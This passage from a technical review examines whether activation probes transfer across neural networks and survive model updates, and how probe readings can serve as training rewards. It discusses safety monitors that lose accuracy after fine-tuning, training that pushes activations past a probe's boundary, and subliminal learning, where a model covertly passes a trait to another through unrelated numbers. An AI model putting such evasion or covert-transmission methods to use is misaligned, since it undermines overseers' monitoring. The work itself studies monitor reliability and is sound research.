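The geometry also requires enough landmarks. On a flat surface, distances to three landmarks that are not in a line identify a single point. If the point may lie above or below the surface, the same three distances fit two points, one on each side. If there are more dimensions that the landmarks do not span, the distances fit a whole circle or sphere of points. The proposal therefore works only if sensations span the directions in which abstract concepts differ.

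Turner thought his example of people blind from birth refuted the idea, because a circuit that checks the usual relative position would miss their concept of a person. The reader answered that a different physical layout wouldn't necessarily affect the concept or the process that checks for it, since nobody knows how the brain's layout relates to the algorithm it runs.

Turner's objection is strong if "distance" means distance across the cortex. But if it means similarity between patterns of activity, a concept could move to another area without changing its distances, just as rotating the activations left the angles at 30° and 60°.

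Blindness also removes landmarks, though. Without anchor 2 in the two-unit example, inputs at 30° and −30° can't be told apart, because both are at an angle of 30° to anchor 1. A circuit that had to find "person" in everyone's brain would need enough landmarks from touch, hearing and smell to work without sight.

Experiments suggest that the shared examples, or anchors, do not have to be identical across networks. Moschella's group trained a classifier on one language model's activations for English product reviews, then applied it to a different model's activations for Spanish reviews, using translated reviews as anchors. The classifier scored 83 on the Spanish reviews, compared with 90 on English ones.

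Bakker and Louizos went further and hid which anchor was which. A matching procedure that used only the distances between anchors correctly identified 20.7% of 600 anchors, compared with 0.16% by chance. Safety probes transferred between models using these partly wrong matches still scored 79.0, compared with 83.2 when every match was right. But all of these models had learned from large amounts of text, and none was missing anything comparable to a sense.

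### What such a reader would store and compute

For Llama 3.1 8B, 300 anchors of 131,072 numbers each come to about 39 million numbers, or 157 megabytes at four bytes per number. The probe adds only 301 more. Each reading takes about 39 million multiplications, roughly 0.5% of what the model needs to process one token. An ordinary probe on one layer needs only 4,097 numbers, but a computer can handle either easily.

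A linear probe that uses cosines in place of angles can be smaller still. If wⱼ is the probe's weight for anchor j, then

Σⱼ wⱼ cos(g(x), g(aⱼ)) = v · g(x) / ||g(x)||, where v = Σⱼ wⱼ g(aⱼ) / ||g(aⱼ)||.

Once the network has processed the anchors, one can compute the direction v and discard the rest. To build a probe for another network, one needs to carry over only the weights wⱼ and combine them with that network's own activations.

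In principle, a brain could follow such a procedure without storing the anchors. Genes would specify one weight for each innate sensory signal. Whenever a signal occurred, the connections from learned areas to a readout cell would change by that weight times the current activity. Over many experiences, these changes would add up to something like v.

The cell would still need connections from every area where the concept might form. It would also have to keep updating them, because as the brain learns, old contributions to v would reflect activity patterns that no longer occur.

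Such a cell would learn from innate signals to respond to the concept, rather than finding it at a fixed location. This is close to Turner's own view that genes shape values through simple signals and learning, so a workable version of the proposal may differ less from his account than it seems from the exchange.

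## Whether larger models converge enough for a fixed readout

Alignment maps and anchor activations must be recomputed for each new network. If large models converged so closely that each concept had the same coordinates in all of them, a fixed readout written for one model would work on the next without this step. There is good evidence that models partly converge in how they arrange inputs relative to one another, but a fixed readout also requires the coordinates to agree.

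### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, if there is a single best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Third, training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks, which should stop them from using their extra capacity in different ways.

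Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another on which images were nearest neighbours. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches out of ten with the 1,024 pairs in the test.

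They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. Suppose a network learns to tell things that occur together from things that do not. Under certain conditions, the dot product between its activations for a and b becomes

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and text, so both networks learn the same dot products. Real pictures and captions do not correspond this neatly, and Huh and colleagues note that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But even in the idealised world, rotating one network's activations would leave every dot product unchanged. The hypothesis could be entirely true without any two models sharing coordinates.

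### Correcting for similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasing a model's size can raise its similarity scores with another model even when the two have nothing in common.

Width has this effect because unrelated activations with many dimensions still overlap somewhat on a limited set of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that shuffling which inputs are paired gives an average CKA score of exactly √(r₁r₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and r₁ and r₂ are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each have 10 effective dimensions score about 0.01 by chance, and two that each have 100 score about 0.10.

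Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that the picture of a dog might go with the caption for a bridge. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

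max((observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

Suppose a small model has a similarity score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Calibration changes the scores to 0.39 and 0.17, which makes the large model the less similar of the two.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

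### Replies and further tests

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

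You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links and the distances between shared neighbours to agree as well. They weighted each match by exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' rescaled distances and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. At τ = 0.1, local agreement fell to 39% of its original level and global agreement to 35%. At τ = 0.01, both were below 6%. Agreement also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. The strictest tests are stricter than many probes would need, since at τ = 0.01 two distances that differ by 10% count as almost no match.

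*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes both accounts. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The new measure therefore mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour test. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no clear trend with model size.

The paper criticises Gröger's result for taking the highest score across layers. The threshold depends largely on the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the highest observed score comes from other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested, though two of the families had only three model sizes each.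 Scaling the activations differently also reversed the trends in one family, for neighbours as well as for CKA. Whether overall geometry converges between vision and language models is therefore still undecided.

The neighbour result also depends on the number of inputs. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few candidates, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available, whereas with millions they must agree on much finer distinctions. Overlap remained far higher between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models, at 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models, judged by reasoning tests, no longer followed the original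 trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

Networks of the same design trained from different seeds are even more similar. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested four pairs of Pythia-410M seeds with between 256 and 16,384 inputs. The fitted trend implies that their neighbour overlap fell by about 4% as the number of inputs increased over that range, while the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%.

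Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models scored as more similar than trained ones. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because it tests only whether two models are more alike than unrelated ones. Comparing them with untrained models shows whether training increased the similarity.

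### Shared neighbours, shared geometry and shared coordinates

These studies concern two kinds of convergence, and a fixed readout needs a third.

| What two networks share | What someone can reuse | What is still missing for a fixed readout |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A detector that labels an input by a vote among its nearest labelled examples | Distances and coordinates |
| Geometry up to rotation | A probe, after fitting a rotation or using anchors | The rotation |
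| Coordinates | A probe, unchanged | Nothing |

A similarity index that is unaffected by rotation and reflection cannot show that two networks share coordinates. If a rotation or reflection Q turns a network's activations Y into YQ, the index gives both the same score. But a readout with fixed weights w gives Yw on the first set of activations and YQw on the second. If Q reverses every sign, the readout's output also changes sign.

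A test for shared coordinates would have to compare unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, without matching the units first. This comparison is not clearly defined for most of the pairs above, because a vision model and a language model may have different numbers of units.

The same gap appears between models that predict how an environment will change. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors on the outputs of several image networks. Over ten passes through the data, the transformer-based predictors generally became more alike in which inputs they represented as nearest neighbours, while a ResNet-based one did not. To combine layers from two predictors, the researchers still trained a small adapter between them.

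### Size and agreement between seeds

Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed rules out effects of architecture and training data. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different starting weights learned more similar representations when the networks were wider. This similarity leveled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that larger networks can agree less across seeds than smaller ones. It compared ResNet image classifiers of many widths and depths, each trained from ten seeds. In the smaller networks, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. In very wide or deep ones, a long series of later layers had nearly the same activations within a network but differed greatly between seeds. A single direction with very high variance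 dominated these layers. CKA, the similarity measure used, mostly reflects such a direction, so weaker features may have agreed better than the scores suggest.

This pattern appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and training on less data produced it in narrower networks too. Increasing network size may therefore make networks trained from different seeds more similar only if the amount of data also grows.

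The evidence from language models is also mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues measured outputs rather than features when they found late convergence between larger Pythia seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared when seeds of four Pythia sizes develop attention heads that attend to the previous word or word piece. The timing in larger models was closer to that in models of other sizes, but it varied more between seeds of the same size.

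Mathematical models show how geometry can converge while coordinates do not. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) describes a limit in which a layer has infinitely many units. In this limit, the average product of two inputs' activations no longer depends on the starting weights, so every seed has the same geometry. Each unit is still an independent random draw from a common distribution, so if 1% of the units in that distribution detect trees, unit 1 has a 1% chance of being a tree detector, however wide the layer is.

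More data does not determine the coordinates either. *From Plato to Aristotle* studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers h and rebuilds it as Wh. For any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ gives the same output. With plain gradient descent from starting weights of ordinary size, none of 48 pairs of runs passed the tests for matching neighbours or geometry at any finite sample size. Runs with weight decay matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards, as did runs that started from small weights or used the same weights to compress and rebuild the input.

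Weight decay works here because it determines VᵀV, which sets the distances between inputs. But applying a rotation Q to V leaves VᵀV unchanged, since (QV)ᵀ(QV) = VᵀV, so weight decay does not determine the rotation. Several of the theory's predictions failed in image classifiers, where runs could share neighbours even without weight decay. The example therefore shows that weight decay can have this effect, but not that it is necessary in practice.

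### Whether training fixes the axes

Some layers allow features to be rotated more freely than others, and training can favour particular axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds matched better unit by unit than they did after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that two trained networks matched less well unit by unit than two untrained ones, except at the narrowest widths. These results are compatible because the first paper's baseline is rotated networks and the second's is untrained networks.

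In language models, the preference for particular axes seems to be mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five model sizes, over the course of training. At the start, matching units directly was no better, within the uncertainty, than matching them after a random rotation. The advantage of direct matching grew most after about 30,000 steps and was still growing at the end of training.

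*Contravariance Theory* argues that the constraints of a task can lead networks to develop the same axes. However, all of these tests allow one network's units to be reordered before the comparison. Two networks could have exactly the same axes in a different order.

Symmetry limits fixed readouts of a transformer's residual stream, regardless of model size. Like a rotation, reversing the sign of every activation in the stream leaves the model's output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Standard starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, and standard training rules treat both signs alike, so every possible training run has an equally likely counterpart with the opposite activations.

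If a fixed linear readout has an AUROC of 0.8 on one of these runs, its AUROC on the other is 0.2. At any model size, its average over all seeds is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. A readout could avoid this limit by ignoring the sign, but it would still need the right direction.

### A test on repeated pretraining runs

No published study seems to have tested whether a fixed readout works better across seeds as models grow. The closest evidence is McCann's finding that dictionary features from one Pythia-70M seed failed on others until he rotated the activations, but he tested only one model size.

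The Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues trained would allow a direct test, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers could train a probe for a property such as part of speech on one seed, then apply it to the same layer of the other nine in four ways:

1. unchanged;
2. after reordering the coordinates and flipping signs to match;
3. after fitting a rotation;
4. after replacing it with a new probe trained on the target model.

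The unchanged probe is a fixed readout for the other nine models because it does not depend on them. Using each seed as the source in turn gives 90 transfers per model size. These transfers are not independent, because they all come from the same ten runs.

By the symmetry argument, the unchanged probes should have an average AUROC of 0.5, so the spread of their scores is more informative. If seeds tended to use the same axis with a random sign, many scores would be far from 0.5 in both directions. If the directions were unrelated, most scores would probably be close to 0.5, and closer still in larger models, because the typical cosine between two random directions falls from about 0.09 in 128 dimensions to about 0.03 in 1,024.

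The other three conditions would show what does converge with size. If the rotated probes came closer to the new probes in larger models, networks from different seeds would be converging in the geometry that matters for that property. If reordering and sign flips did nearly as well as a rotation, the networks would also be converging on the same axes.

The researchers should also include runs that share their starting weights and differ only in data order. The symmetry argument does not apply to these runs, because the starting weights already fix the signs and numbering of the units. If an unchanged probe worked on them, it would be because of the shared starting weights, so the result would not show that large models converge on the same coordinates from different starting weights.

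## How long a probe stays valid when its model is trained further

Developers usually keep changing a language model after pretraining. They train it to chat or reason, adapt it to a customer's data, or compress it to make it cheaper to run. A frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the model changes, is far more likely to still work after such an update than on a model trained from another seed. Some updates still make the probe much less accurate.

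### Why features stay roughly in place

Any unit in a hidden layer could have become the tree unit. Once unit 1 has done so, moving the feature to unit 2 would not lower the loss. A partial move would probably raise it, because later layers would receive a signal they were not trained to use. Further training therefore tends to adjust the feature where it is.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang's *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Two started from the weights of a network already trained on everyday photographs, and two started from random weights. CKA between the two pretrained classifiers ranged from 0.82 in an early block to 0.16 in the last. Between the two that started from random weights, it never exceeded 0.05. Kornblith and colleagues found far higher CKA between seeds on ordinary photographs, so the difference between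 the two pairs may be unusually large on this task.

Averaging two networks' weights is a better test than CKA of whether features kept their coordinates. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged networks that had started from the same trained weights, and the result lost no accuracy on X-rays or other pictures. Averaging networks trained from random weights worked badly, even when both had started from the same random weights. Features apparently settle into their coordinates during training, so two networks need to share some of that training, as well as their initial weights, for their coordinates to match.

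Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, found the same contrast in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After fine-tuning for the same task, each updated model could be blended with the original with only a small loss, but a RoBERTa pretrained from scratch could not.

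Qin and colleagues also took the weight changes that the original model had learned for a task and added them to the updated models. The benefit of adding them shrank quickly at first, then levelled off well above zero. This benefit was largest in the last of the four models, which had trained longest, so the kind of new text mattered more than the amount.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting model may not have matching features. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuned copies of one language model can fall into a few groups, and that weights from different groups do not blend well. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining sometimes makes fine-tuned copies harder to blend.

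### How much frozen probes lose

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. Duan used three add-ons, one for general instruction following, one for safe refusals and one for removing personal details from text, and tested each both separate from the weights and merged into them. The twelfth, QLoRA, trained a safety add-on on a quantised model.

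The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among harmless ones with similar wording. Duan fitted each probe at six layers, using five random seeds to sample the probe's training data. Every comparison is between a model and its own updated version.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
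|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for unsafe requests. Some of the fine-tuning dealt directly with personal information, which may explain part of the difference. But fine-tuning on refusals did little damage to the probes for unsafe requests, so training on a probe's subject does not always damage the probe.

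The harmful-prompt probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### A moved direction or a lost feature

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property or because the property now lies along a different direction. To find out which, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so a linear probe could still read the property from the updated models.

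However, a new probe might have learned to detect a different feature that predicts the same labels. Duan's other repair makes this less likely. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. The map could not learn a different feature from the labels because it was fitted without them.

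All 111 probes that needed repair met Duan's standard for recovery, which was to regain half the loss or reach an AUROC of 0.70. That standard is lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. Repaired probes for personal information scored 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when Duan paired the activations of different prompts.

Refitting recovered less accuracy in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* by Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026). They followed a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe that identifies which task a prompt has assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the model kept less of the information, or that a linear probe could no longer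 read all of it.

All these updates trained the model for purposes unrelated to the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model on the probe's own readings can push activations across the probe's decision boundary.

### From base models to chat and reasoning models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested larger changes. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

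The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor. The table gives AUROC for the frozen probe and for a new probe fitted to the successor.

| Base model | Base AUROC | Successor | Angle | Frozen probe | New probe |
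|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

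The frozen probes lost at most 0.011 and often gained. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the changes ran from −0.015 to +0.053.

These results look much better than Duan's, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's probes for unsafe requests also used XSTest, and they were the most stable of his four kinds. Token position may matter too. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that authorship probes carried over from base to post-trained models with little loss at positions within the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

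### How accuracy survives a rotation

Unrelated directions in a large activation space are almost at right angles, so a turn of 35° leaves the old and new directions closely related. To estimate how such a turn affects a probe, suppose that the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two normally distributed clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are a distance d apart. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probe at an angle θ to the line between the centres, the distance in this formula falls to d cos θ.

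Suppose the centres initially differ by (2, 0) in two dimensions, so the probe reads only the first coordinate. An update can turn this difference by 35° in more than one way.

| Difference between the centres | Frozen probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Turned, same length: (1.64, 1.15) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Second coordinate added: (2, 1.4) | 0.92 | 0.96 |

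In the last row, the successor separates the prompts along an additional direction. The frozen probe cannot use that direction, but it still works as well as it did before. Tsatsos's results partly fit this pattern, since a new probe trained on each successor did better than the original probe did on the base model.

The frozen probes also scored higher than the angle predicts for all four distilled models, but not consistently for the chat models. For the distilled Llama model, the new probe scored 0.930 and the formula predicts about 0.886 for the frozen probe, which scored 0.897. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe does not use.

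The angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for probes trained on one topic and applied to another within the same model. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 98% for a cosine weighted by how much the data vary along each direction.

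Much of the change in a probe's direction may happen when a base model is first trained into a chat model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two Olmo models. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those from later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, but the later stages had similarities of at least 0.998 with each other.

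### Probes carried across pretraining

Pretraining changes a model for much longer than most fine-tuning does. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probes were small transformers that took input from many layers, because linear probes did poorly even on the checkpoint they were trained on.

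A probe trained at step 200,000 of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model scored an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the final checkpoint. On the open 8-billion-weight model Apertus, a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, where a new probe scored 0.786. Some of this stability may come from the questions, since a probe that detects hard questions could keep working even if the model's features changed. A second probe design, which learned an add-on to the model's weights, declined faster, from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo 3.

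### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through unrelated text. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave: if the two models start from the same weights, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. A simple version of the argument starts with a small weight change Δ that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the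 student's by about JΔ. A small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ||JΔ||²,

which is never negative, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) connect this to directions in activation space. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. They argue that the trait rarely transfers between models because each model represents it in a different direction.

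Later experiments show that a shared base model usually helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher was trained to count letters, and training on its unrelated answers did not help a student from another model family.

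Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student models shared, using Pythia models with 160 million weights. The released models meant to differ only in starting weights did not meet that condition, so the researchers trained their own. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming it.

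| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In OLMo models, by contrast, sharing only the random starting weights gave no clear advantage, but sharing a trained model still gave one. A shared trained model also mattered more than shared random weights in Neyshabur's image classifiers.

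The effect also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the effect vanished when all the weights were trained, but Tang and colleagues later produced it with all the weights trained. When students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so students can learn the preference more directly.

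### What to check after an update

The maintainer of a monitor should test the old probe on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, run through the updated model. Examples held back from the probe's original training will do if the labels describe the prompts, such as whether they contain a phone number. If the labels describe the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer was deceptive, the maintainer has to collect and label new answers. Probes based on anchors need the same check, because they can also lose accuracy after an update.

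The false-alarm threshold needs a separate check, because adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can push many harmless prompts over the threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones, though the probes' AUROC barely changed.

The harmless prompts used to reset the threshold should come from the monitor's actual use, because a threshold can perform much worse on a different set of prompts. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. If ten of 1,000 harmless prompts exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

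Comparing the old probe with a refitted one shows how much accuracy the monitor loses by keeping the old probe. On the distilled Llama model, the old probe scored 0.897, close to its original 0.908, but a refitted probe reached 0.930. If only the refitted probe does well, refitting or realigning the activations is enough. If both do badly, the updated model may no longer represent the property in a form that a linear probe can read, and the monitor may need another layer or another kind of probe.

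## Training a model on the readings of a probe

A developer can use a working probe to train a model as well as to monitor it. For example, if the probe detects false claims, the developer can reward outputs in which it detects none. Turner's imagined designers had to specify their tree-counting reward before the AI had learned anything, a problem that fitting a probe partway through training avoids. But the model keeps changing after the probe is fitted, and the probe's readings influence those changes.

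### The training loop

The general procedure has five steps.

1. Train the model until it represents the property.
2. Run labelled examples through the model and fit a probe to its activations.
3. Have the model produce new outputs and score them with the probe.
4. Update the model's weights so that its outputs score better.
5. Keep the probe as it is, or refit it to the updated model, and return to step 3.

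Let h be the activation for an output, and let z = w · h + b be the score of a linear probe. A positive score means the probe detects something unwanted, such as a lie. Developers can use this score in three ways.

The first is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is −z, the weights change on average in the direction of

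−z ∇log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to output y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The score enters only as a number that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage each output.

A developer can instead add the score to the loss and let the gradient pass through the activations. The gradient of z is then Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the model's weights. Suppose a lie scores 0.4. A reward only trains the model to tell that lie less often, whereas the loss can also change the weights so that the same lie scores −1.2. The loss can therefore move the feature directly, while a reward may move it as a side effect, as any update can.

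The third option is to use the probe to label pairs of outputs as better and worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the original model's probability, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe is not used after the pairs are labelled.

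### Rewards read from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. They trained Gemma 3 12B and took labels from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked out the factual claims in Gemma's long answers and checked them by web search. They used these labels to fit one probe to locate claims and another to detect false ones.

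When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Gemini graded many of these responses. Two more probes were trained to predict those grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, explains that with a probe, most of the cost of fact-checking comes from training the probe, which is then cheap to run. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

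The trained model, used with the probes, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The table shows the sources of this reduction per 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers.

| Source of the reduction | Fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the model more careful in the rest of it | 35 |
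| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

Someone who ran the trained model without the probes would keep only the first 10. The untrained model also produced about 31% fewer hallucinations with the monitor when its own corrections appeared in the text. A large part of the 58% therefore comes from running the monitor rather than from training on the probes' scores.

The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve merely by making fewer claims. But Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers also checked the grades by hand.

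During training, the reward probes did not read the model that was changing. The researchers ran each of its responses through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probes there. For a linear probe, the score of a response y would be

z = w · h₀(y) + b,

where h₀(y) is the frozen copy's activation. Training can change y, but it cannot change h₀, w or b. If an update rotated the trained model's activations without changing its text, the reward would stay exactly the same. Training therefore gains nothing by moving the feature, and the feature that the probe reads stays in place because the copy's weights never change.

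A probe on a frozen copy of the original model reads only how that copy represents the text, so it cannot detect a plan that the trained model develops but does not reveal in its text. This drawback matters less for factual claims, which appear in the text, than for planned deception.

After training, Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes on the trained model's own activations to pick the best of 32 candidate responses. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were about the same as with the frozen copy. This suggests that training on the reward had not moved the feature far, though the test used a single seed.

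### Preference labels and a loss compared

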